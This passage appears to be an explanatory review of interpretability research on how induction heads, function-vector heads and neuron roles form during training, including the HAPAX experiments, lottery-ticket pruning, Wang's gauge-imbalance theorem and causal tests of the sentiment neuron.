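These experiments give causal evidence about how induction heads form. They can't show whether other kinds of in-context learning depend on induction heads, because the task requires the model to find a match and copy its label.

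### Function-vector heads

Few-shot tasks often require an answer that is not in the prompt, such as "Cairo" in the capital-city example. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. Adding this representation to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

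To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that Greece might be paired with Beijing, and replaced the head's output with its average from the normal prompts. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. But the two scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of heads, so ablating many induction heads would also remove some function-vector heads.

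Controlling for this confounder changed the result. When Yin and Steinhardt chose which heads to ablate purely by induction score, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage. In the smallest model, ablating either type had similar effects.

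The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

Induction heads could still have been important earlier in training. In the Pythia language models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction.

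Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, some heads may implement both mechanisms, and their induction scores may fall as they take on more functions. Saved checkpoints aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

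Such an experiment has to allow for heads that change roles. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that models of about a billion parameters learn induction early and retain it, but the heads responsible keep changing. In Pythia, some heads that mattered when the ability formed had no effect on it by the end of training.

### Models that copied by another route

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried to train language models with much less induction. Their first attempts failed, which shows how hard it is to remove a mechanism that training rewards.

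They first added the average prefix-matching score of all heads to the training loss, to penalize the model for attending in the usual induction pattern. In one version, they calculated the score on separate sequences of random tokens. The model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept using it on ordinary text.

In another version, they calculated the penalty on the training text itself. Prefix-matching scores fell on both kinds of text, but the model could still copy. Its heads attended one position away from the usual place, where a previous-token head could have written the identity of the needed token. This would have let the model get the information without using the penalised pattern.

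The team also reset heads during training, giving a head new random weights whenever its prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way developed three times as many induction heads as a normally trained one. When they also reset the optimiser's stored state for those heads, training stalled and the prefix-matching scores of all heads rose.

If researchers had looked only at the model's prefix-matching scores, the penalty on ordinary text would have seemed to work. They could then have concluded that some other ability didn't need induction, even though the model was still performing induction in another way. Researchers who intervene on training therefore need to test the behaviour that the mechanism produces, as well as measure the mechanism.

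### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues then removed the reward for copying instead of penalising a particular attention pattern. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but the loss ignores every token that a simple induction circuit could predict correctly. A token at position *j* belongs to the ignored set *M* if it and the token before it have already appeared together:

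*M* = {*j* : (*x*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ) = (*x*ⱼ₋₁, *x*ⱼ) for some earlier *i*}

If "Mrs Dursley" comes up twice, the second "Dursley" doesn't count towards the loss, but "Potter" does count the first time "Mrs Potter" comes up. A model that copied "Dursley" after every "Mrs" would get no credit when it was right and a high loss when it was wrong. HAPAX therefore actively discourages copying, as well as removing the reward for it.

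The study first appeared in November 2025, and these results come from a revised version. The main comparison was between two 1-billion-parameter models trained on 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which dropped 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's.

Dropping nearly a third of the training signal could harm a model regardless of which tokens are dropped. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a third model that ignored as many tokens in each text as HAPAX did, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for HAPAX. HAPAX therefore copied poorly because of which tokens were dropped, not how many. They ran this control for only 5,000 steps, so it doesn't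 test whether the number of dropped tokens affected the few-shot results at the end of training.

The HAPAX model also developed fewer strong induction heads. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point, most of them in a sudden burst. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and its score rose gradually. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token that an induction head would promote.

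Şahin and colleagues tested whether other in-context learning survived, using 34 few-shot tasks in which the model must produce an answer instead of picking it out of the input. These included translating words, forming plurals and naming capitals. Each prompt had five examples. In the standard setting, the correct answer could appear among the examples' answers, as it often does when a task has few possible labels. In the other setting, the researchers chose examples whose answers differed from the correct one.

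The table gives average accuracy. "HAPAX, strict" also ignores tokens that nearly match an earlier pair, such as the same word with and without a space in front, and drops 52.5% of tokens in total.

| Model | Standard setting | Correct answer kept out of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 1 billion parameters | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| HAPAX, 1 billion | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| HAPAX, strict, 1 billion | 10.9% | 12.8% |
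| Normal, 2.8 billion | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| HAPAX, 2.8 billion | 25.2% | 30.3% |

In the standard setting, the smaller HAPAX model did significantly better than the normal model on 13 tasks and significantly worse on 9. When the examples didn't contain the answer, it did better on 26 tasks and worse on 2. Şahin and colleagues conclude that abilities beyond copying can develop even when training greatly reduces copying.

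The averages probably exaggerate HAPAX's advantage in the second setting, because HAPAX teaches a model not to predict repeated pairs of tokens, and in this setting repeating an answer is always wrong. In the standard setting of the sentiment task, where the answer is either positive or negative, the normal model scored 64.6% and the HAPAX model 17.4%, far below chance. In the second setting, the correct answer is kept out of the examples, so all five have the wrong label. There the normal model scored 2.7% and the HAPAX model 36.8%. These scores depend so much on whether a model repeats labels that they are a poor measure of its ability to judge sentiment.

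Tasks whose answers rarely repeat give a fairer comparison, because their scores are nearly the same in both settings. On four language tasks, such as forming plurals and past tenses, the normal model averaged 30.3% and HAPAX 39.8%. On eight translation tasks, they averaged 4.3% and 6.1%. These results show that HAPAX learned the tasks, but they don't prove that it is better at them, because the normal model may still lose some points by copying an example's answer by mistake.

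The timing also counts against the idea that other abilities can develop only after the burst of induction heads. When the examples left out the correct answer, accuracy began to rise at about the same point in normal and HAPAX training. Şahin and colleagues repeated the 1-billion-parameter comparison with two more seeds, using different hardware and numerical precision. In the normal runs, the token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600, while accuracy on the few-shot tasks stayed below 3% until step 3,000. Accuracy then rose together in the normal and HAPAX models.

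The main comparison and the one at 2.8 billion parameters each used one seed per condition. Counting the two extra seeds, four pairs of runs support the broad result. They are enough to show that few-shot learning can survive a large reduction in copying, but too few to measure small differences between the methods.

### What the token-loss difference measures

HAPAX models never showed the sudden rise in the token-loss difference. Their score even got worse as they learned the few-shot tasks. Şahin and colleagues then calculated the difference only from texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, the normal model showed no sudden rise either, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The abrupt improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed is therefore mostly an improvement in copying.

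Function-vector heads also developed in the HAPAX model, and ablating them reduced its few-shot accuracy. These heads can therefore form without the usual burst of strong induction heads first, which largely answers Yin and Steinhardt's question.

The trained normal model depended more on earlier parts of the circuit than the HAPAX models did. Ablating the two strongest previous-token heads reduced the normal model's accuracy almost to zero but lowered the HAPAX models' accuracy less.

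### Adding copying instead of removing it

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite intervention. They left the architecture and loss unchanged and added short pieces of text designed to encourage induction. Each consisted of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again.

Sabry and Belz compared this forward-copying data with ordinary text, with text whose added pieces repeat the 20 tokens in reverse order, and with a mixture of both directions. At the start of training, the added pieces came before about half of the ordinary examples, and this share fell steadily to zero. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and averaged their main results over three seeds. All models of one size had the same computing budget, so the added pieces replaced some ordinary text.

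At the two smaller sizes, the added copying produced strong induction heads in earlier layers, but few-shot performance barely changed on 14 standard benchmarks or on 19 simple tasks such as choosing or altering words. At 1 billion parameters, benchmark scores again differed little, but the model trained only on ordinary text was clearly better at the simple tasks.

The table shows two more results for the largest models. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss on new text, so lower is better. The last two columns give the relative change in the average score on the simple tasks after the researchers ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads.

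| Training data | Perplexity | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 14.1 | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| Forward copying added | 14.9 | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| Backward copying added | 14.9 | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| Both directions added | 14.9 | −8.7% | −4.0% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that researchers can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it more. The smaller models support this best. At 1 billion parameters, the intervention didn't clearly strengthen induction. Among the heads they examined, 12 had positive copying scores in the model trained on ordinary text, compared with 6 in the model trained with forward copying. The comparison at this size therefore can't show what happens when a model gets stronger induction heads.

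Another problem is that the added copying replaced other training text. All the models with added copying were worse at predicting ordinary text, which could have cancelled a benefit from induction. The ablation results are also compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, because the answer to some of the simple tasks is a word already in the prompt, and Sabry and Belz didn't exclude function-vector heads from the ablation.

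### Could a few weak induction heads be enough?

In-context learning in general now seems unlikely to depend on the sudden formation of many strong induction heads. HAPAX removed that step, and models still learned from a few examples to form plurals, name capitals and translate words. The narrower claim that induction heads copy text is much better supported. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

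Models also seem to develop fewer induction heads when something else does the copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave 1.7-billion-parameter models a separate component for copying. In a test on 128-token sequences, the rest of the model had 4 induction heads instead of the usual 13 to 15, and the complete model copied random sequences better than an ordinary one.

The best defence of the original claim is that HAPAX weakened induction heads but didn't eliminate them. After a 66% reduction, the model could still repeat roughly a third of the random sequences, up from 13.3% at step 5,000, so some copying must have developed later. One head still had a prefix-matching score above 80%. Singh and colleagues found that one induction head could be enough to learn their task, and the BERT experiments suggested that grammar needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention structure. Few-shot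 learning might likewise need a little induction early on but not benefit from more.

The strict version of HAPAX offers some support for this. It reduced copying by 89%, and average few-shot accuracy fell well below the normal model's in the standard setting. But it also removed more than half of the training signal, and Şahin and colleagues did not run a control that dropped the same number of tokens at random. The strict model still named capitals correctly 29.1% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the normal model, and it was better at translation. That pattern would be hard to explain if in-context learning depended on induction in general.

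Part of the remaining prefix matching may be largely unrelated to copying. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as assembling words from several tokens. Şahin and colleagues patched the output of a layer containing such a head from a partly trained model into an untrained one. The untrained model's highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, although its later heads had learned nothing. Some heads may therefore attend in a weak induction pattern whenever information about previous tokens is available.

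Defenders could also point out that Olsson and colleagues meant induction more broadly. They proposed that large models match similar patterns as well as identical ones, so that "Greece: Athens" could help a model complete "Egypt:". HAPAX removes the reward only for exact copying, and even its strict version covers only tokens with similar representations. If heads that carry concepts or tasks count as induction heads, the original hypothesis could still be right. But broadening the term this way makes the hypothesis predict less about any particular head.

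A more decisive experiment would train several models, each with a different share of the copyable tokens dropped until the end of training, and compare each with a control that drops the same number of random tokens. If few-shot accuracy fell below that of the controls as copying approached zero, even a small amount of induction would matter. It may be possible to prevent induction completely in small models. According to Şahin and colleagues, George Wang and Daniel Murfet prevented it from forming in a 3-million-parameter language model by changing how much each token counted in training. Models that small can do few of the tasks in question, so the experiment would have to work in much larger models.

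## Do a neuron's starting weights decide what it becomes?

Before training, the neurons in a layer differ only in their weights, which the software draws at random. If two neurons had the same incoming and outgoing weights, every training step would change both in the same way, so they would stay identical unless another source of randomness, such as dropout, separated them. The starting weights must therefore have some influence on which neuron does what. It is much harder to say which property of the weights matters, or whether anyone could pick out the neuron in the untrained film-review network that will respond to praise.

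Suppose a researcher finds that the neurons that responded slightly more to praise before training usually became praise neurons. This correlation doesn't show that the early preference caused the later role. Larger incoming weights can make a neuron seem more selective and could also affect how it learns, so the early preference might have contributed nothing. A neuron's role may also depend on its neighbours, because once another neuron detects praise, there is less error left to correct.

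### Controlling the start

Researchers can separate these influences by changing one part of the starting conditions and training again.

| Design | What stays the same | What changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data order | Starting weights | Order of the examples | How much the starting weights leave open |
| New starting weights | Data and their order | All the random weights | Whether the starting weights matter at all |
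| Reset or exchange | Data and all other weights | Weights of chosen units | Whether those particular weights matter |
| Rescaling | Data and everything the untrained network computes | One property of the weights | Whether that property matters by itself |

A researcher who gives a network entirely new starting weights can compare accuracy but can't follow a particular neuron from one network to the other. Exchanging all the weights of two neurons in the same layer only swaps their labels, so an informative exchange has to move some of the weights and leave others, for instance the incoming weights but not the outgoing ones.

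Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, changed only the data order and the random alterations of the training images. They trained two copies of an image classifier from the same starting weights, mixed the finished weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ in every proportion α from 0 to 1, and measured the error *E* of each mixture:

barrier = max over α of *E*(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − average of *E*(*W*₁) and *E*(*W*₂)

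If both networks have an error of 8% and the worst mixture has 60%, the barrier is 52 percentage points. A barrier near zero suggests that the two runs found essentially the same solution. The smallest network, which classifies handwritten digits, had a barrier near zero. For all the larger networks, the worst mixtures did no better than guessing, so the starting weights did not determine where training ended.

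The barrier disappeared when they made the copies later in training, after 2,000 steps (about 3% of the total) for ResNet-20 and after about 20% of training for ResNet-50. At least by this measure, the outcome was largely settled by then. But the barrier describes whole networks and doesn't show which neurons took on which roles.

In much smaller models, the starting weights can determine more of the outcome. *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) compared pairs of models that each had a single activation unit. Two models with different starting weights sometimes ended up with weights of opposite sign, but this never happened when the starting weights were identical, however thoroughly the researchers shuffled the data.

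### Lottery tickets

The best-known experiments on starting weights come from research on pruning, which removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network, removed the smallest weights, and reset the remaining ones to their starting values. They then trained this sparse network. In most experiments they repeated the cycle many times, typically removing about a fifth of the remaining weights each round.

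On handwritten digits, a network pruned to 21% of its weights did better when trained from its original starting values than from new random ones. It reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast and was half a percentage point more accurate. When trained from the original values, a network with only 3.6% of its weights left still matched the full network. Frankle and Carbin called such subnetworks "winning tickets" because their connections had drawn lucky starting values.

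The comparison keeps the same connections and changes only their starting weights. But Frankle and Carbin had chosen those connections by training from the original weights, so the connections weren't chosen to suit the new weights. The experiment shows that the original weights and the chosen connections work together, but it doesn't show that those weights were good independently of the connections.

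Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork inside the full one, and said they had not tested this. Their results show that a subnetwork can learn alone, but not that it does most of the learning when the rest of the network is present.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) reported a conflicting result in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. When they removed whole channels from image classifiers, the original starting weights were no better than new random ones. When they removed individual weights, the benefit of the original starting weights depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With 80% of a ResNet-50's weights removed and a small learning rate of 0.01, the network reached 90.9% accuracy from its original starting weights and 89.7% from new ones. At the more usual rate of 0.1, both accuracies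 were higher and the original weights had almost no advantage, with 91.8% compared with 91.7%.

(Liu and colleagues also argued that the *trained* weights of a channel-pruned network are no better a starting point than random ones. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) found the opposite after choosing the learning rates for further training more carefully.)

Frankle and Carbin had seen the same sensitivity to the learning rate. They replied that a network that keeps 20% of its weights may still have enough spare capacity to learn from almost any starting weights, but that the starting weights matter after heavier pruning. The 2019 study by Frankle and colleagues supports this, with a qualification. "Warmup" means raising the learning rate gradually from zero.

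| Network | Weights kept | Full network | Original starting weights | New starting weights | Randomly chosen connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 3.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| VGG-16, learning rate 0.01 | 5.5% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| VGG-16, learning rate 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| VGG-16, learning rate 0.1 with warmup | 1.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

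At the high learning rate, the original weights of VGG-16 didn't help unless training started at a lower rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that small steps keep the trained weights close to their starting values, so those values continue to matter. Frankle and colleagues connect the pattern to data order. They found that pruned networks reached full accuracy only when changing the data order no longer led them to a different solution.

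### Rewinding to an early step

For larger networks trained in the usual way, resetting the remaining weights to their values at step 0 didn't work, so researchers "rewound" them to their values from a little later in training. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) found that a ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights matched the full network if they rewound it to step 500 or later. Step 500 comes shortly after the first pass through the training images.

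They then tested what the first 500 steps had contributed to the weights. Combining the signs of the weights at step 500 with their sizes at step 0 was no better than starting from scratch, while combining the sizes from step 500 with the original signs recovered part of the benefit. Shuffling the step-500 weights removed all of the benefit, whether they were shuffled within each layer or only among a single neuron's connections. The benefit therefore depends on which connection has which weight, not only on the overall mix of values.

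Some of this damage may reflect how far each change moved the weights. Across the experiments at step 500, the distance moved and the final accuracy had a correlation of −0.67. But exchanges of signs and sizes that moved the weights by similar distances had quite different effects, so distance does not explain all of the damage.

The early steps also depend on the data. Training first on random labels did not help. Training without the labels, for example by predicting how far an image had been rotated, could roughly replace the early phase but took about 32 times as long. So in these networks, good starting weights already contain some information about the images.

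### Two neurons that compute the same thing

The pruning experiments measure a network's accuracy, but a network can reach the same accuracy with its neurons in different roles. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, found a way to choose which neuron learns a feature without changing what the network computes before or after training.

A hidden ReLU neuron with incoming weights *w* and output weight *a* contributes *a* × max(0, *w* · *x*) to the output. Doubling *a* and halving *w* leaves this contribution unchanged for every input. Wang describes a neuron by the direction of *w* and two numbers:

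*q* = *a*‖*w*‖

δ = *a*² − ‖*w*‖²

Here ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. The direction and the coefficient *q* completely determine what the neuron computes. The imbalance δ records only how the neuron's size is divided between its output weight and its incoming weights. Take two neurons with the same direction and *q* = 1/8, but opposite imbalances:

| | δ = +32 | δ = −32 |
|---|---|---|
| Output weight *a* | 5.657 | 0.022 |
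| Length of incoming weights ‖*w*‖ | 0.022 | 5.657 |
| Coefficient *q* | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Rate factor for changing *q*, *a*² + ‖*w*‖² | 32.001 | 32.001 |
| Rate factor for turning *w*, *a*/‖*w*‖ | 256 | 0.0039 |

Given the same error, both neurons change their coefficients equally fast, but the first turns towards a new direction about 65,500 times as fast as the second, for two reasons. A neuron's incoming weights affect the output only through *a*, so a larger *a* gives them a larger gradient. A change of a given size also turns a short weight vector further than a long one.

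The imbalance also lasts under gradient flow, the idealised form of training with infinitely small steps that Wang mostly studies. If *B* measures how the network's current error varies with the neuron's response, then *a* changes at the rate −‖*w*‖*B* and ‖*w*‖ changes at the rate −*aB*. Both *a*² and ‖*w*‖² therefore change at the rate −2*a*‖*w*‖*B*, so their difference δ stays constant.

### Why the early lead lasts

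Wang's main theorem concerns *m* neurons that learn one target feature, max(0, *u* · *x*), where *u* is a vector of length 1. All the neurons start with *q* = 1/*m* and the same direction, at most 60° from *u*. The inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution.

If every neuron has the same imbalance, they all turn towards *u* together, and each ends up with 1/*m* of the feature. If one neuron instead has the imbalance +*D* and all the others have −*D*, then for large enough *D* that neuron's direction converges to *u* and its coefficient to 1, while every other coefficient converges to 0. The two networks' predictions match at the start and at the end. Moving +*D* to another neuron makes that one carry the feature instead.

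The head start guarantees this result only because the slow neurons can't catch up later and take a share. They learn from the same error that the fast neuron is removing. The fast neuron gets close to the target in a time proportional to 1/*D*, after which the loss shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to *D*. Once almost no error is left, the slow neurons almost stop rotating. Wang proves that their total remaining rotation is at most a constant times 1/*D*². Because they stay well away from *u*, any contribution from them would make the output wrong, so training shrinks their coefficients to zero.

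In the finished network, the slow neurons correlate with the output without causing it. As a slow neuron's coefficient vanishes, its output weight goes to zero, but its incoming weights keep a length of about √*D*. With *D* = 32 and a starting angle of 45°, the formulas imply that each slow neuron still has a correlation of about 0.64 with the network's output, and that its activations are typically 32 times as large as those of the neuron that produces the output. Ablating a slow neuron leaves the output unchanged, whereas in the network with equal imbalances, ablating any one of eight neurons removes an eighth of the output.

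Wang simulated training with eight neurons and *D* = 32, and it followed the course the theory predicted. When Wang trained the network on a finite sample of 512 to 8,192 inputs, the chosen neuron took over the feature in all 20 runs at every sample size. It also did so when Wang slightly varied the neurons' starting coefficients, directions and imbalances.

Another experiment used two target features and eight neurons with different starting directions. Wang gave two of the neurons a positive imbalance and the rest a negative one. When the two positive neurons started nearer different features, they learned both features in all 20 runs at each of three strengths of imbalance. When Wang gave the positive imbalance to a different pair, leaving every starting direction and coefficient unchanged, the new pair learned the features instead. But when both positive neurons started nearer the same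 feature, they learned both features in only 15 to 17 of the 20 runs, depending on the strength of the imbalance. In the remaining runs, other neurons kept part of the second feature. A neuron's role in this network therefore depends on both its starting direction and its imbalance.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, no biases, Gaussian inputs, one target feature and neurons that start as exact copies. It holds for gradient flow and for gradient descent with small enough steps. It also requires a large imbalance, and the proof needs a larger *D* when there are more neurons. Standard initialisation draws the weights of all the neurons in a layer from the same distributions, so it would almost never produce one neuron with an output weight 256 times the length of its incoming weights alongside seven with the opposite proportions. Wang shows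 that the imbalance *can* decide which neuron learns a feature, but not that it usually does.

Part of the result holds in any ReLU network without normalisation layers, whatever its depth. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights by ρ and multiplying its outgoing weights by ρ makes the incoming direction turn ρ² times as fast at that moment. Wang doesn't prove that the advantage lasts in deeper networks. Weight decay makes δ shrink exponentially, and some optimisers remove the effect completely because they treat all such rescalings alike.

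### A race between neurons, and what the network later forgets

An earlier study had linked the same kind of imbalance to specialisation, in which a few neurons carry out the computation and the rest stay largely inactive. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" networks to imitate fixed "teacher" networks. Previous research had suggested that students with S-shaped activation functions specialise and students with ReLU do not. By choosing the starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues produced a ReLU student that specialised and a student with an S-shaped activation function that did not.

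To explain this, they analysed a linear network with two hidden neurons that learn the same simple task. Each neuron's speed of learning depends on

*k* = √(4*s*² + λ²)

where *s* measures how strongly the inputs predict the answer, and λ is the output weight squared minus the squared length of the incoming weights, the quantity that Wang calls δ. With *s* = 1, an imbalance of 0 gives *k* = 2 and an imbalance of 4 gives *k* = 4.5. The faster neuron accounts for more and more of the data, which leaves less for the other to learn from. If it finishes before the slower one gets going, the network has specialised. What matters is the difference between the two imbalances, since raising both can keep the race close.

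In nonlinear student networks with two hidden neurons, the strongest influence was how unequal the starting output weights were. Jarvis and colleagues also tried a more realistic model, an autoencoder that compresses pictures of simple 3D shapes into a short list of numbers. Shrinking the weights of the early layers and correspondingly enlarging those of the last encoder layer caused the numbers to separate properties of the picture more cleanly, with similar reconstruction error.

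Specialisation may matter most when a network has to learn a second task. If one of two neurons handled the first task, the other is spare. If the second task is very similar, the network can reuse the first neuron with little harm, and if the task is very different, it can use the spare one. It forgets the first task most when the two tasks are moderately similar, because it reuses the first neuron for a task that doesn't quite fit. If both neurons share the first task, the network has to reuse both, and the less similar the second task is, the more it forgets.

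This affects elastic weight consolidation, a method for preventing forgetting. It adds a penalty to the loss for the second task:

(ξ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ*)²

*W*ᵢ* is a weight's value after the first task, *F*ᵢ estimates how important the weight was for that task, and ξ sets the strength of the penalty. In a specialised student, the method can protect the neuron that handles the first task and leave the other free to learn the second. With ξ at 0.01 or 0.0001, this student did well on both tasks. When the neurons shared the first task, they were equally important to it, so the method could not protect one and leave the other free. A strong penalty then stopped the student from learning the second task, and with a weak one it forgot the first.

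These experiments change the starting weights, which may affect forgetting in ways other than through specialisation. Jarvis and colleagues found that even a student that specialised on the first task showed the steady pattern of forgetting if the output weights for the *second* task started large and unequal. Specialisation after the first task is therefore not enough to predict what a network will forget.

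### When only the starting direction differs

In Wang's theorem, the neurons start with the same direction and different imbalances. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for neurons that start with equal imbalances and differ only in direction. Their imbalances are equal because every neuron starts with tiny incoming weights of the same length and an output weight of zero.

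Abedsoltan and colleagues study inputs that fall into *K* clusters, with a different direction in input space determining the right answer in each. They call a neuron specialised if its incoming weights lie close to the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and that cluster's predictive direction. They prove that every neuron specialises to a single cluster early in training, and that which cluster depends only on the direction of the neuron's starting weights.

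Neurons can behave so independently because the network's output is almost zero at first, so no neuron noticeably changes the error that the others learn from. Training in effect moves each neuron's weights toward a local maximum of one quantity, the average of the right answer times the neuron's activation. Every maximum with a positive value belongs to exactly one cluster, and a neuron's starting weights determine which maximum it ends up near. If the starting directions are random, a neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the clusters. The probability that *m* neurons cover all *K* clusters is greater than 1 − *K*e^(−*m*/*K*), which is over 99% for 200 neurons and 25 clusters.

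The theorem covers idealised data and the period before the neurons start to compete. Later in training, the neurons share an error, as in Wang's network, and some could lose their roles. The experiments trained networks of 4,096 hidden neurons to the end on artificial data with 25 clusters. With ReLU, 15.7% of the neurons that mattered for the output had specialised, compared with 77.7% with GELU, a smoother function common in language models. Randomly rotating the weight vectors removed almost all specialisation.

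These shares were similar across three runs with different starting weights and data orders, but the runs don't test whether a neuron's starting direction decides its cluster. To test that, researchers could point one neuron's starting direction towards another cluster before training, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the neuron's role changes.

Specialised neurons can still respond to more than their own cluster. About a third of the specialised ReLU neurons in this experiment got half or less of their total activation energy from their own cluster. A researcher who looked only at activations could therefore misjudge what such a neuron had learned to compute.

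### Language models

The main experiments in these studies used image models or small networks trained on artificial data, so they are not direct evidence about large language models. The closest evidence comes from Singh and colleagues' small transformers, in which any of eight heads could learn the task on its own.

Wang's design could work in a language model. Many recent models use gated neurons, which contribute *a* × φ(*g* · *x*) × (*v* · *x*), where φ is a nonlinear function and *g* and *v* are two sets of incoming weights. Doubling *a* and halving *v* leaves this contribution unchanged. Researchers could rescale a few neurons this way in an untrained model without changing its predictions, then train it and an unchanged copy on the same data. If features moved to or away from the rescaled neurons, the relative scale of those neurons' weights would have been the cause.

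The effect would probably be weaker in most language models than in Wang's equations. These models train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. A large output weight would then no longer produce large updates to the incoming weights, although short incoming weights would still turn faster than long ones. Of the two neurons with *q* = 1/8, the faster would initially turn roughly 256 times as fast as the slower, down from about 65,500 times.

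## Which other well-known claims about neurons were tested causally, and what happened?

Researchers have tested class-selective neurons and induction heads by retraining networks. They have tested most other well-known claims about neurons only on finished networks, by silencing the neurons, changing their values or editing weights. A claim can fail such a test in four ways:

- No effect: changing the neurons leaves the behaviour as it was.
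- Not specific: the change also damages behaviours that the neurons supposedly have little to do with.
- Not unique: the neurons can do the job, but so can others.
- A different claim: the effect is real, but it is evidence for something other than what people concluded from it.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, a design common before transformers. It read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and kept a running summary as a list of 4,096 numbers. One of these numbers took clearly different values on positive and negative reviews, even though the training data didn't label them as such. On film reviews from IMDB, a simple threshold on this "sentiment neuron" labeled 92.30% of them correctly,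 while a classifier that used all 4,096 numbers reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues thought the small gap suggested that the neuron held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

They also intervened on the neuron. The model wrote enthusiastic reviews when they fixed the neuron at 1 and complaints when they fixed it at −1. They published samples of these reviews but no score, and some of the complaints contained praise.

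Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether a classifier needs the neuron. Using the original model, they trained classifiers with and without it on four collections of reviews:

| Inputs to the classifier | Film reviews (SST) | Film reviews (MR) | Product reviews | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
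| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every collection except SST, where accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons. Most did better than a classifier using the sentiment neuron alone.

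The sentiment neuron is therefore not unique. Radford and colleagues showed that one neuron is nearly enough to classify a review, but this doesn't show that the other 4,095 lack the information. The comparison with random groups is slightly unfair to the single neuron, since a classifier with 100 inputs can combine many weak signals. But Donnelly and Roegiest also found other single neurons that rivalled the sentiment neuron.

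This experiment doesn't rule out that the language model uses the neuron when it generates text, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the inputs of a separate classifier, after the model had run. Their result shows what a classifier can infer from the other neurons. To test whether the model itself uses the neuron, researchers could hold it at its average value while the model generates text, and have people rate the tone of the output.

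The steering claim therefore still stands, mostly because no one has tested it. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes the same intervention as a way to control the tone of fake reviews. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained the language model again, a strong sentiment neuron appeared with its sign reversed, so the neuron isn't a fluke of one training run.

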